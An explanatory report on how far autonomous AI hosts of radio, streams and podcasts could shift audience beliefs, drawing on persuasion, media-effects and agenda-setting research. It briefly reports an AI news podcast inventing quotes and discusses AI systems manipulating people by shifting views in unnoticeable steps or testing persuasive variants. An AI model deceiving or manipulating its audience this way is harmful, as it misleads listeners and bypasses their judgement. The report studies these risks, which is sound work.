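# How far autonomous AI media personalities could change what audiences believe

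## What an AI media personality is and how its influence is measured

An autonomous AI media personality, or AI host, is an AI system that presents a continuing programme or channel, such as a radio station, live stream, podcast or social media account. It keeps the same name, voice and manner each time and largely decides its own content, most of which no person writes or approves. For example, AI models chose the topics and answered callers without human intervention on radio stations that the company Andon Labs set up, according to Android Authority's *Gemini, Claude, and ChatGPT were asked to run a radio station*.

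People worried that a few voices could steer a mass audience long before AI hosts existed. In 1922 the American journalist Walter Lippmann saw citizens as largely at the mercy of powerful persuaders. By 1960 Joseph Klapper had reviewed the research and concluded that mass communication mostly reinforces the opinions people already hold. The economists DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009) recount both views in *Persuasion*. More recent findings still conflict over how much campaigns persuade voters and how long the effects last, as the political scientist Druckman (2022) shows in *A Framework for the Study of Persuasion*. He explains that researchers studied different speakers, audiences, topics, outcomes and settings, so findings that look contradictory often concern different questions. Any estimate of AI hosts' influence can go wrong in the same way, starting with which broadcasters it counts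 as AI hosts.

### What counts as an AI host

A synthetic voice alone does not make an AI media personality. NBC Sports announced that it would recreate the voice of Jim Fagan, a narrator who died in 2017, for title sequences, show openings and promotional spots in its basketball coverage. That voice would introduce other people's programmes, not present its own. A cloned voice that reads human-written scripts is not a host either, because any influence the words have comes from the writer.

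Thy, a presenter on the Australian station CADA, comes much closer to being an AI host. Thy has the photograph and cloned voice of a real woman who works in the finance department of the station's owner, ARN. But the trade site radioinfo reported that AI also generates what the voice says in each break. If the test is who chooses the words, Thy is an AI host or nearly one.

Human creators who use AI are harder to classify. Someone who drafts with a chatbot, then edits the result and takes responsibility for it, is still the host. Meta's assistant Muse, released in September 2026, can research a podcast, record it in artificial voices and store it on Meta's own servers. Podnews' *More fake shows on the way, as Meta’s Muse gets into podcasting* (2026) counted more than 20 shows already stored there. Such a show has a human creator if a person picks each subject and checks each episode, but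 an AI host if the person only types one instruction. Outsiders often cannot tell which kind of show they are hearing. Podnews, for example, wondered whether the man who claims to run one of these podcast networks exists.

Some programmes pair an AI personality with a human presenter. At the radio station José 97.5, GeeGee Guzman shares a show with an AI-generated personality named Coyotec. According to Jacobson (2026), in *Entravision*, the station's owner credits the pairing with attracting younger Latino men. Because Guzman also presents the show, it would be difficult to attribute any change in the audience to the AI.

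A private chatbot is also outside the category, because it has no programme or shared audience and the user usually chooses the topic. Chatbots still matter a great deal to the argument because researchers have mostly tested them.

### Three formats

An AI host can reach people in three formats. In a broadcast, all listeners hear the same words and cannot reply. In private conversation, the host talks with one audience member at a time, using the persona they know from the programme. In the mixed format, listeners can talk back during the show, or each hears a personal version of it.

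Neuro-sama, a streamer on Twitch and Bilibili, belongs to the mixed format. It is an AI version of a VTuber, a performer who appears on screen as an animated avatar. *My Favorite Streamer is an LLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that Neuro-sama has a language model in place of the human actor behind most VTubers. Viewers write in a live chat and can pay to have a message highlighted, which may give the host a new question to answer. When the audience is large, most viewers at any moment are watching Neuro-sama answer somebody else, so their experience is probably closer to watching a broadcast than the word "interactive" suggests.

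The Washington Post's AI podcast uses the mixed format in a different way. Chappell (2025) reports in *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI* that software selects stories to fit the listener's reading history, one language model turns each story into a short script, a second checks the script for accuracy, and an artificial voice narrates it. The Post also planned to let listeners ask follow-up questions. Human journalists supply all the underlying reporting, so the podcast is just short of a full AI host, but a model that only summarises still makes editorial choices. Post staff complained of scripts that invented quotes or presented a source's opinion as the newspaper's own position.

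Format matters because a system may have more influence in a conversation than in a broadcast. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, point out that a conversational system can adjust its approach to each reply, and that long interactions let it change someone's views in steps too small to notice. A host that only broadcasts can't adjust to replies, but it may still change views gradually to some extent if people listen for years.

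### What a host might change

A host could affect what people believe to be true, their attitude to a policy or a politician, how much importance they give an issue, or what they do. These outcomes can move separately, and a standard model of attitudes makes it easy to see how. Druckman writes an attitude as a weighted sum:

Attitude = v_1 × w_1 + v_2 × w_2 + …

Each v is a person's evaluation of something on one dimension. Each w is the weight the person gives that dimension, and the weights add up to 1. Druckman's example is a new housing development that someone expects to help the economy and harm the environment. Suppose this person scores it +6 on the economy and −4 on the environment, and weighs the two equally. Their attitude is then +1, mildly favourable. A host could lower it by convincing the person that the promised jobs will never arrive, which would change a factual belief and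 so reduce the +6. Or the host could talk about rivers and wildlife every morning. If this shifts the weights to 0.3 for the economy and 0.7 for the environment, the attitude falls to −1 without any change in the person's beliefs about the development. Agenda-setting, the effect of media coverage on which issues people think important, changes the weights.

Opinion change is an even weaker guide to behaviour, so a host that persuades its audience may not change how they vote or whether they donate. Druckman describes an experiment in which messages about the health and food risks of climate change raised support for clean energy policies. In a companion experiment, messages of the same type made people less likely to join a climate advocacy group, perhaps because talk of losses also reminded them how little time and money they had to spare.

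An AI host can change what its audience believes through persuasion or manipulation. The Oxford researcher Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, describes persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject. Manipulation bypasses their judgement by deceiving them or exploiting biases in how they think. El-Sayed and colleagues, who treat manipulation as a kind of persuasion, concede that the distinction is hard to draw in practice, since a fitness coach may cite sound medical evidence while also shaming the client. Measurements of opinion change generally count both. They also count unintended changes, which is useful here because an AI host could shift its audience's views merely through the stories it tends to choose.

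### Control groups, points and standard deviations

People change their minds for many reasons, so a before-and-after comparison is weak evidence that a message changed them. Researchers therefore compare a treated group, which gets the message, with a control group, which does not. If they assign people to the groups at random, the groups should differ only in the message and by chance, and a large sample reduces the chance differences.

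*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Participants marked their belief about a topic on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then discussed it for at least five rounds with an AI model that argued for one side, while a control group read information cards that also favoured one side. Everyone then marked the scale again and took two tests of behaviour, one asking for a commitment in principle and the other for money. The comparison therefore shows how much more an AI conversation changes beliefs and behaviour than one-sided reading does. The model's effect might well have looked larger against a control group that had read nothing.

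Such studies usually report a point shift, which is the difference in average agreement between the treated and control groups on a 0–100 scale. If the treated group averages 56 and the control group averages 52, the shift is 4 points. Yes-or-no questions fit the same scale if yes scores 100 and no scores 0, because the average is then the percentage who said yes. But a 4-point rise in average agreement is not equivalent to a 4-point rise in the percentage who say yes, because everyone's agreement with a policy can rise by 4 points without anyone moving from opposition to support.

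Studies that use other scales often report shifts in standard deviations (SDs) instead. An SD measures how widely answers spread around their average. In a bell-shaped distribution, about two-thirds of answers lie within one SD of the average. If the SD is 25 points, a 5-point shift equals 0.2 SD. The SD is larger on a topic that divides people more sharply, so the same 5-point shift equals fewer SDs.

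### Being offered a programme and hearing it

Outside the laboratory, people tend to choose media they already agree with, which researchers call selective exposure. Comparing a station's listeners with everybody else therefore does not isolate the station's influence, because the two groups would have differed anyway. *Identifying the effect of persuasion* (Jun and Lee, 2022) uses the example of the American channel Fox News, whose viewers may watch it because of their politics rather than get their politics from watching it. One remedy is to compare places where cable companies happened to carry the channel with similar places where they did not.

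That comparison measures the effect of being *offered* a programme. The effect of *hearing* it is larger, because many people never take up the offer. DellaVigna and Gentzkow cite a 1998 door-to-door campaign in New Haven that raised turnout from 44.8% to 47.2% among the households on its list, a gain of 2.4 points. The canvassers reached only 27% of those households. If the campaign had no effect on the rest, it raised turnout among the people it did reach by 2.4 ÷ 0.27, or about 9 points.

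The larger figure describes people who take up an offer when they get it, so it does not apply to everyone else. Jun and Lee note that Fox News might sway people who watch it whenever their cable package includes it, but have no effect on Democrats who would never choose it.

### The persuasion rate

Economists often go one step further and ask what share of the people reached, and not already convinced, a message converts. They call this the persuasion rate:

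f = (y_t − y_c)/(e_t − e_c) × 1/(1 − y_0)

- y_t and y_c are the shares of the treated and control groups that hold the view or take the action in question.
- e_t and e_c are the shares of those groups that actually received the message.
- y_0 is the share that would hold the view or take the action with no message at all. Researchers can rarely observe it, so they usually put y_c in its place.

Suppose an AI host broadcasts in one region but not in a similar one next door. Support for a policy is 52% in the first region, where 40% of people tune in, and 50% in the second, where nobody does. The difference in support (0.02) divided by the difference in exposure (0.40) is 0.05. With baseline support of 50%, the second part of the formula is 1 ÷ 0.50, or 2, so the persuasion rate is 0.05 × 2 = 0.10, or 10%. The effect of the same broadcast could therefore be reported as a 2-point shift across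 the region, a 5-point shift among listeners or a persuasion rate of 10%.

The persuasion rate can look large when few people received the message or few were left to persuade. DellaVigna and Gentzkow imagine mailers that raise turnout by 1 percentage point, where only 10% of the target group received one and 80% would have voted anyway. The persuasion rate is then 0.01 ÷ (0.10 × 0.20), or 50%. If turnout had risen by 3 points, the formula would have given 150%, which is impossible for a share of people.

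Jun and Lee trace the fault to a mismatch in the formula, which divides the effect on people who respond to the offer by the unconvinced share of the whole population. If the listeners in the example had started at 80% support, only a fifth of them would have been open to conversion, and a 5-point shift would mean that the host converted a quarter of them. For the population as a whole, Jun and Lee show that the data are enough to establish only a lower bound, which is the usual rate multiplied by the difference in exposure. In the example, that is 10% × 0.40, or 4%. The true figure could be higher, but the published rate often overstates it. Persuasion rates are best read alongside the shift in percentage points and the size of the audience.

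### A yardstick

To compare such different studies, this report uses its own labels for a lasting shift among regular listeners: *marginal* below 1 point, *modest* from 1 to 5 points and *substantial* above 5. No published standard sets these cutoffs, and others could reasonably choose different ones.

The yardstick measures lasting change, so a shift recorded at the end of a single session can't be taken at face value. The shift of about 10 points that Simon reports from a large British experiment with chatbots would be substantial only if it lasted. The yardstick also applies only to regular listeners, so a host's effect on a population depends on how many people listen as well. The imaginary broadcaster above moved its listeners by 5 points, at the very top of the modest range, and its region by 2 points, which could decide a close referendum.

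## What happened when persuasive radio and television reached new audiences

### Why researchers expected small effects

Klapper based his conclusion that media mostly reinforce existing opinions on two decades of research. In 1940 the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues interviewed the same voters in Erie County, Ohio, every month during a presidential campaign, and few of those voters switched sides. The people who followed the campaign most closely had usually made up their minds already. Many others got their political views from relatives, friends and workmates, some of whom passed on what they had heard on the radio.

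Klapper explained such findings by arguing that people choose programmes they agree with, interpret and remember the content in ways that suit them, and belong to groups that discourage them from changing their minds. A broadcast therefore tends to strengthen the opinions they already hold. Klapper did expect media to be powerful when an issue was so new that the audience had no opinion on it.

Some recent experiments fit this account. Druckman describes one by Stanley and colleagues, who asked people about five low-profile issues, including fracking and drone strikes, and then gave them arguments for their view, against it or both. Whichever arguments they read, people were more likely to keep their first opinion than to change it. But Druckman points out that a message may fail because the audience is protecting its opinions or because the message isn't very good. In other experiments,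 on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty, people with strong views also shifted their opinions.

The early surveys also could not show what voters would have done without the campaign broadcasts, because most voters in 1940 could hear the campaign on the radio. More interviewing would not have solved this. Broadcasts that stopped people from defecting would have looked as if they had no effect.

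Economists later filled the gap with natural experiments, in which an accident, rather than a researcher, determines who can receive a station. For example, a hill might block a radio signal, or one cable company might sign a contract two years before its neighbour. If the accident is unrelated to local politics, places with and without the station are almost as comparable as if the station had been assigned at random. Researchers can partly check this by comparing how those places voted before the station existed.

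### Fox News, town by town

Fox News went on air in October 1996, and by November 2000 it was available in about a fifth of American towns with cable. Whether a town got the channel depended heavily on its cable company. Most towns had only one company, cable systems had room for a limited number of channels, and companies signed with Fox at different times. By 2000 AT&T Broadband offered Fox News in 32.5% of the towns it served, and Adelphia in 7.5%.

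DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007), in *The Fox News Effect*, compared towns that had Fox News on cable with towns that did not, using 9,256 towns in 28 states. Between 1996 and 2000, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns with the channel, after adjusting for each town's population, location and cable system. Voting trends in the two groups had not been diverging before 1996, so the channel probably did not just arrive where voters were already turning right. Nationally, the gain was 0.15 to 0.2 points, or about 200,000 votes, in an election decided by 537 votes in Florida.

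Estimates of Fox News's persuasiveness depend on who counts as a viewer. In one survey sample, 16.6% of people said they had watched the channel in the past week, but only 3.5% recorded a full half-hour of it in a viewing diary. Fox News converted 3% to 8% of its non-Republican viewers under the looser definition and 11% to 28% under the stricter one. The stricter definition gives a higher rate because it attributes the same number of votes to fewer viewers.

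Here the persuasion rate is also roughly the point shift among the viewers whom cable brought to the channel, because the corrections for existing Republicans and for turnout nearly cancel out. By the yardstick of 1 and 5 points, the effect on these viewers was between modest and very substantial. It also seems to have lasted, since DellaVigna and Kaplan found no sign of it shrinking between 2000 and 2004. Turnout also rose, mainly in Democratic districts, which suggests that some of the new Republican votes came from people who would otherwise have stayed at home, rather than from people who switched parties.

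The estimate is less solid than its fame suggests. An earlier draft of the same paper had found no effect. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, later checked the cable records against better data and found that nearly 40% of the places in the comparison group actually had Fox News on cable. With corrected data, the effect remained but fell to between 0.26 and 0.36 points, roughly half its original size. The drop is a little odd, because random mislabelling normally hides part of an effect, so correcting it should have raised the estimate.

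By the later 2000s nearly every cable system carried Fox News, so Martin and Yurukoglu needed another source of chance variation in viewing, and they used channel numbers. People watch a channel more when it has a low number, and the number Fox News got depended largely on when each local system had upgraded its equipment and which other new channels it was adding at the time. A position one standard deviation lower added about 2.5 minutes of viewing a week, which raised the Republican vote by 0.3 points among people who watched more because of the channel's position. Satellite subscribers, who had one line-up nationwide, did not watch more Fox News in places where cable gave it a low number, so cable companies were probably not placing it to suit local tastes. The same extra minutes of MSNBC, a rival that later turned liberal, had no clear effect.

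Martin and Yurukoglu then built a model of viewers who choose channels partly for their political slant and whose own views shift towards that slant as they watch. They estimated that if no cable system had carried Fox News, the Republican vote share would have been 0.46 points lower in 2000, 3.59 points lower in 2004 and 6.34 points lower in 2008. The effect increased as the channel's audience grew and its coverage moved to the right. Yurukoglu told the American Economic Association that the effects were larger than the two had expected.

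The 2008 figure needs caution because it implies that without Fox News on cable, Barack Obama would have won by about 20 points, a bigger landslide than Ronald Reagan's in 1984. In a two-party race, 6.34 points of vote share is almost 13 points of margin. The channel numbers provide evidence about the effect of a few extra minutes of viewing a week, and the model extrapolates from that to removing the entire channel while every other channel stays as it was. The estimated persuasion rates were 58% in 2000, 27% in 2004 and 28% in 2008, so the rate was highest in the year when Fox News had its smallest estimated effect on the vote.

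### Father Coughlin

Father Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest in Michigan, is a closer parallel to an AI host than a cable channel is, because he was a single presenter. He built his own national radio network by buying airtime and drew about 30 million weekly listeners in the 1930s. He supported President Franklin Roosevelt at first, but by 1936 he was attacking him as a tool of bankers and communists. Later in the decade his broadcasts became openly antisemitic.

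Wang (2021), in *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion*, estimated how Coughlin's attacks affected Roosevelt's vote. Wang calculated how strong Coughlin's signal was in each county and how strong it would have been over flat ground. Comparing counties with the same flat-ground signal isolates the differences in reception caused by hills and mountains. A signal one standard deviation stronger cut Roosevelt's share of the 1936 vote by 2.4 percentage points. Stations that did not carry Coughlin had no such effect. The drop also appears in the change from 1932, before Coughlin turned against Roosevelt, so it does not simply reflect a long-standing dislike of Roosevelt in places with good reception.

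Calculating the persuasion rate takes two more steps. In 1938 the polling company Gallup asked people whether they had listened to Coughlin regularly before the 1936 election. From the answers, Wang estimated that the same increase in signal raised the share of regular listeners by 12.1 percentage points. Dividing the 2.4-point vote shift by 12.1 gives a shift of about 20 points among the listeners whom better reception brought in. Wang estimated that Roosevelt would have won 70.7% of the vote without the broadcasts, and dividing 0.20 by 0.707 gives a persuasion rate of 28%.

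That is a very large effect for one broadcaster, but the listening estimate is the least reliable number in the calculation. Gallup's respondents were recalling habits from a year and a half earlier, and the surviving data record only their state, not their county. If signal strength changed listening by twice as much as Wang estimated, the persuasion rate would be half as large. Jun and Lee's lower bound is also far smaller for the whole population, including people who would never have tuned in, at 28% of 0.121, or about 3.4%.

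The effect lasted for years. Counties with better reception in 1936 still gave Roosevelt less support in 1940 and 1944, about 3 points less for each standard deviation of signal strength, although Coughlin had left the air by the 1944 election. Cities with good reception of his broadcasts in the late 1930s were also more likely to have a branch of the German-American Bund, a pro-Nazi organisation.

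In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Demagoguery on the airwaves* (2021), Wang put the usual persuasion rate for news media at 6% to 20%. He suggested that Coughlin might have exceeded it because few other speakers like him were on the air, listeners were desperate for an explanation of the Depression, and many trusted him as a priest. Coughlin's effect was larger among Catholics and smaller in counties where more people could read. Broadcasters without a national following may have moved votes too. According to ICPSR's *Rediscovering how mid-century conservative talk radio influenced American politics* (2024), Engist, Matzko and Merkus argue that a growing network of grassroots conservative talk radio broadcasters did so in the 1950s and 1960s.

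### RTLM in Rwanda

Before and during the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, the popular station Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM) urged violence against the Tutsi minority. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) combined village-level data on the station's reception with prosecution records, and attributed about 51,000 perpetrators, or roughly 10% of the overall violence, to the broadcasts.

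Much of RTLM's influence spread indirectly. Yanagizawa-Drott estimated that the station caused more militia violence by drawing in people from neighbouring villages than it did directly in villages that could receive it. People passing on what they heard seems to have multiplied the station's effect in Rwanda, whereas Lazarsfeld had seen the same process in Ohio and took it as a reason to think that radio itself was weak.

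Critics have raised two objections to the estimate. One is that it relies on reception, which shows who could have heard RTLM but is a poor measure of who did unless researchers know a good deal about how Rwandans used radio. The other, from the political scientist Scott Straus, is that the broadcasts mattered only within a wider context of violence. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and violence in the Rwandan genocide II* finds this plausible and notes that Yanagizawa-Drott's method cannot disprove it. Straus's argument is compatible with the estimate, since a station could add a tenth to the killing where militias were already organised and add nothing in a country at peace. Even on the published figure, about 90% of the violence did not depend on RTLM.

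German radio is another reason to consider the political context as well as the medium. In *Radio and the Rise of Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues found that access to radio reduced the Nazi vote between 1930 and 1933, when political news had an anti-Nazi slant. That effect vanished in 1933, soon after the Nazis took control of broadcasting.

### Hannity and Carlson

All these studies compare having a station with not having it. *Misinformation During a Pandemic* (Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, 2020) came closer to comparing individual hosts. Sean Hannity and Tucker Carlson presented the two most watched cable news programmes in the United States, both conservative shows on Fox News. In February 2020, Carlson warned viewers about the new coronavirus while Hannity played it down. Hannity changed his tone gradually, starting late in the month.

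In a survey, Hannity's viewers reported changing their behaviour later than other Fox News viewers did, and Carlson's viewers reported changing theirs earlier. Counties where Hannity was more popular relative to Carlson had more cases and deaths in the early weeks of the pandemic. Since viewers choose their programmes, Bursztyn and colleagues also used local sunset times, which affect how many people see each programme because more people watch television after dark. They found the same pattern with this method.

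Sunset may be linked to the spread of a virus in some other way, and the deaths are several steps removed from anything a presenter said. Still, the study is a good test of Klapper's exception, because almost nobody had a settled opinion about the coronavirus in February 2020, and two hosts with similar politics on the same channel seem to have influenced their audiences in different ways.

### Why one advertisement does much less

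Trials of political advertisements have found much smaller effects. In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analysed 146 experiments that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020 through the testing company Swayable. The experiments covered 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 participants. The average advertisement moved voting intentions by 2.3 points in the 2018 races for Congress and other lower offices, by 1.2 points in similar races in 2020 and by 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. Participants gave their answers straight after watching, and Hewitt and colleagues expect effects in a real campaign to be much smaller.

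This archive is less prone to publication bias than the broadcasting studies because it contains every experiment that Swayable ran for these campaigns, including those with disappointing results. No such archive exists for natural experiments, and a researcher who finds that a radio station had no effect may struggle to publish the result. The gap between the effects of stations and advertisements is therefore probably somewhat smaller than it looks.

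The gap can even disappear when effects are expressed as persuasion rates. DellaVigna and Kaplan calculated a rate of about 8% for laboratory experiments from the 1990s in which people watched a single 30-second political advertisement. That matches the top of their range for Fox News under the looser definition of a viewer. But the laboratory rate is based on what people said they would do when asked a few minutes after the advertisement, whereas the Fox News rate is based on votes, some cast years after the channel arrived.

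A station can move votes in several ways that an advertisement can't. The most obvious is viewing time, since somebody who watches for an hour a week sees as much material in a year as in 6,240 thirty-second advertisements. The effects clearly don't add up one for one, because at 0.8 points each, every viewer would have converted within weeks. But even if nearly all of the repetition has no effect, the small remainder could produce the shifts that Martin and Yurukoglu found. A station can also keep renewing an effect that would otherwise fade before election day.

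A station can also affect more than one race. In 2000 Fox News raised the Republican vote for the Senate by about 0.7 percentage points, although it barely covered any Senate candidates except Hillary Clinton and Rick Lazio, who were running in New York. In the two months before the election, two leading Fox News programmes mentioned Clinton and Lazio 99 times and all other Senate candidates 73 times. Yet the effect in New York was not significantly larger than elsewhere. DellaVigna and Kaplan conclude that the channel changed people's general politics, not their opinion of particular candidates. An advertisement for one candidate is less likely to do that, and in a competitive race the opponent will be advertising too.

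### What the estimates cannot separate

When Fox News reaches a town, its presenters, the facts they report and omit, their slant and their choice of subjects all arrive together. DellaVigna and Kaplan say they cannot tell whether the slant won votes or whether the heavy coverage of subjects such as national security did, which would be agenda-setting. Wang's estimate has the same limit. Coughlin had a famously beautiful voice, a clerical collar and a simple story about who had caused the Depression, and the signal map cannot show how much of the 2.4 points came from each.

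The Hannity–Carlson comparison removes part of this problem by holding the channel constant, but it doesn't separate each man's influence over his audience from the content of his warnings. If Hannity's viewers would have reacted the same way to a stranger reading his scripts, the study provides little evidence about the effect of personality. Experiments that assign people to a programme, such as one that paid Fox News viewers to watch CNN, avoid the problem of viewers choosing what they watch, but they also test the presenter and the content together.

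Comparisons between places also miss effects that occur everywhere at once. If Fox News led Republican politicians or rival channels to change their messages, voters in towns without Fox News would have noticed too, so the difference between towns with and without the channel would not include the effect of those changes. Politicians who echo a channel add to its influence, while a competitor that moves in the opposite direction, as MSNBC did from about 2006, may offset some of it.

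### Which conditions an AI host would share

For a new AI host, the small and moderate estimates are probably a better guide than Coughlin's 28%. Coughlin had few rivals, and in 2000 the effect of Fox News was smaller in towns with more cable channels. An AI host faces more competition than Coughlin or Fox News did, and if AI makes persuasive programmes cheap to produce, opponents can produce them cheaply too.

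However, competition protects an audience only if the competitors differ. Martin and Yurukoglu also estimated how far a channel's owner could swing the vote between the parties by changing its slant. Their estimates for 2008 were 15.7 points for Fox News alone and 28.9 points for a single owner of Fox News, CNN and MSNBC. They describe this as a worst case because the estimates assume an owner who cares only about votes, and the figures rest on the same model as the 6.34-point estimate. Still, the estimated influence was larger under common ownership, and many AI hosts that seem to compete could similarly share an underlying AI model. If that model leaned one way on a question, listeners who switched between hosts would escape less of its influence than they thought.

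The Depression, the Rwandan war and the first weeks of COVID-19 all left people looking for someone to explain events. An AI host that broadcasts around the clock will be on air when the next emergency begins, but people may not turn to it. Coughlin and Hannity already had the trust of large audiences when their crises came, and RTLM operated alongside armed militias. A newly launched AI persona has no church, party or army behind it, so it would first have to build a loyal following, as Neuro-sama has done with entertainment.

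AI hosts could have an advantage that Coughlin lacked, because they could write dozens of versions of a segment and test them at little cost. Hewitt and colleagues found that theories about what makes an advertisement persuasive, such as a negative tone or an appeal to emotion, predicted very little, and that what worked in 2018 often failed in 2020. Testing worked better, and it was common for an advertisement to be 50% more persuasive than the average. Their simulations suggest that campaigns should spend more than a tenth of their media budgets on finding such advertisements. But for a typical presidential advertisement from 2020, a 50% improvement would mean moving voters by 1.2 points instead of 0.8, measured before the effect had time to fade.

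## How coverage changes which issues people think important

Research on agenda-setting isolates one possible source of Fox News's influence, its choice of subjects. In 1963 the political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful" in telling them what to think about. If he was right, an AI host that talks all day could influence its audience a lot without arguing for anything, because it has to pick a new topic every few minutes.

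### From airtime to importance

In the usual account, repeated coverage makes an issue come to mind more easily, so people rate it higher when a pollster asks what the country's biggest problems are. They may then give it more weight when they judge a leader, which researchers call priming. Priming changes the weights in Druckman's formula. After a week of stories about weak defences, a president whom voters already rate badly on defence would therefore lose support, even if no story mentioned the president.

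Framing is the angle the coverage takes. *Framing the Hacker* (2025), a study of German media, distinguishes how often and how intensely the media cover a topic from the perspectives they offer on it. A host who talks about high rents every morning may convince listeners that housing matters, which is agenda-setting. If the host always attributes high rents to planning rules and never to low wages, that is framing. The boundary between the two isn't sharp. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004), in *Agenda-Setting Research*, describe how the field grew from studying which issues get attention to studying which aspects of an issue do, and this brought it close to framing.

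### Chapel Hill and the problem of cause

During the 1968 presidential campaign, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most. They compared the answers with the amount of coverage each issue received in the news media that served the town. The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. Many similar studies followed, and McCombs reports that the vast majority found correlations of 0.5 or more.

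These correlations cannot show that coverage caused the concern. Editors may choose stories that their readers already worry about, and a war or a riot will alarm both editors and readers. McCombs and Shaw also compared the media with voters as a group, so their result does not show that individual voters' priorities matched the news they had seen.

In *A Matter of Perspective?*, Geiß (2022) combined 21,537 interviews from the German election campaigns of 2009, 2013 and 2017 with 24,463 news stories, and analysed the data in 20 ways. All 20 analyses supported agenda-setting, but the estimated size of the effect depended on the method. If 10% of people name an issue as the country's most important problem, and the average person sees ten more stories about it, that share is predicted to rise. The predicted rise was 10 to 17 percentage points when Geiß compared issues across the whole public,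 as McCombs and Shaw had done, but 2 to 5 points when Geiß followed the same individuals from one interview to the next.

The lower range is a better guide to how a host might affect a listener, although it still does not come from a randomised experiment. It may be a little low, because people recall their media use imprecisely and Geiß's estimates grew when exposure was measured in more detail. Pooling many studies does not establish cause either. Geiß cites a 2007 meta-analysis by Wanta and Ghanem that found strong support for agenda-setting, but it pooled studies that compared issues across a whole public.

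### Altered newscasts

To establish cause, researchers had to change the news themselves. For *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982) recorded a national newscast each evening, cut some stories and spliced in real reports from an archive. The next day, they showed the edited newscast to residents of New Haven, Connecticut, who thought it was the previous night's news. They repeated this for four days. Participants rated the importance of eight national problems before the first broadcast and again 24 hours after the last.

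The first experiment had 28 participants. About half saw four stories on weaknesses in American defence, totalling 18 minutes, and the rest saw none. Among those who saw the stories, defence rose from sixth to second place in the list of problems, while its rank in the control group stayed about the same. The second experiment divided 44 people into three groups, which saw extra coverage of defence, pollution or inflation. Among those who saw the relevant coverage, pollution rose from fifth to second and defence from sixth to fourth. Coverage of inflation had no effect, probably because participants had rated its importance at 18.5 out of 20 before the experiment.

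Where the coverage worked, it shifted importance ratings by the equivalent of roughly 7 to 13 points on a 0–100 scale. That is a large effect for less than 20 minutes of television, but the estimates are imprecise because the groups were so small. Iyengar and colleagues also assigned people to each version of the news in whole viewing sessions of five to ten, not individually. People in the same session sometimes chatted, so the experiments contain fewer independent observations than their 28 and 44 participants. However, Iyengar and Kinder's *News That Matters* reports the same main finding from a longer series of experiments and from opinion surveys.

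The evidence for priming was less consistent. In the second experiment, ratings of Jimmy Carter's record on defence correlated with ratings of his overall performance at 0.88 among people who saw the defence stories and 0.53 among the others. The pattern was similar for pollution and inflation. But in the first experiment, the defence stories weakened the correlation between ratings of Carter's defence record and ratings of his competence, from 0.58 to 0.03. With about 15 people in a group, correlations can vary this much by chance.

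Iyengar and colleagues also tested how the effect works. The viewers who remembered the most about the stories did not change their priorities the most, which suggests that coverage does not work by giving people more information to remember. An issue can apparently become more important even to people who can say little about the coverage. Viewers who listed more objections to the stories changed their priorities less (a correlation of −0.40), and people who knew more about politics raised more objections. Many people listen to the radio while doing something else, and these results suggest that half-listening may not protect them much, since it leaves them less able to object.

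### Small outlets that published together

King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, ran their experiment in the real press, whereas the New Haven participants watched what the experimenters showed them. Over nearly five years, they recruited 48 mostly small American outlets, 33 of which took part in the main experiment. For each trial, two to five outlets agreed on a subject within a broad policy area, such as immigration or climate, and prepared articles on it. King and colleagues then chose two similar consecutive weeks and randomly picked one for publication, using the other as the control. They ran 35 such trials between October 2014 and March 2016 and counted the Twitter posts about each policy area.

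A typical trial added about three articles, which raised the number of posts on the policy area by 19.4% on the first day. Over the week the gain was 13,166 posts, or 10.4% of the whole week's posts. The study's headline figure of 62.7% is higher because it compares the week's gain with a single day's posts. The effect had faded to about zero by the sixth day. It was similar for Democrats and Republicans, for men and women, and across regions.

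The balance of opinion in the posts also moved 2.3 percentage points towards the articles' position. The articles may have changed some people's minds, or they may only have prompted people who already held that position to post.

This is the strongest evidence that small outlets can affect a national conversation, but the experiment measured what people talk about in public, which is not quite the same as what they think important. King and colleagues also chose weeks that they expected to be quiet, when a new story has less competition. Every trial used a pack, so the results don't show how much one outlet would have achieved alone. An outlet's size probably matters too. In an informal comparison, King and colleagues found that posts about water quality jumped by more than 300% in a day after an unexpected *New York Times* story about fracking and drinking water.

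### After the mass audience

The altered newscasts date from a time when most Americans got their national news from a few television networks. Bennett and Iyengar (2008) suggest that these shared channels may be one reason researchers found strong media effects in the 1980s and 1990s, and they expected later findings to be less settled. Audiences have fragmented a great deal since then, which could weaken agenda-setting because each outlet reaches fewer people and different outlets may cover different issues.

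Outlets have kept covering much the same issues, at least in the cases researchers have checked. Vargo and Guo (2017), in *Networks, Big Data, and Intermedia Agenda Setting*, found that American online media had very similar agendas in 2015. *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* were more likely to follow online partisan sites than to lead them. *Network Analysis in Communication Research* (2026), a review, cites a correlation of 0.96 between the issue networks of pro-government and opposition media. It also describes a study in which the priorities of Barack Obama's and Mitt Romney's supporters matched those of several types of media, including outlets that favoured the other party. Some of this similarity must come from events that every outlet reports. People who agree that the economy is the main issue can also still blame different politicians for it.

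Geiß also found no steady decline in agenda-setting as Germans gained more media to choose from. The effect was strongest in the 2009 election, but it was stronger in 2017 than in 2013. Three elections are too few to establish a trend, but they are evidence against a collapse in agenda-setting.

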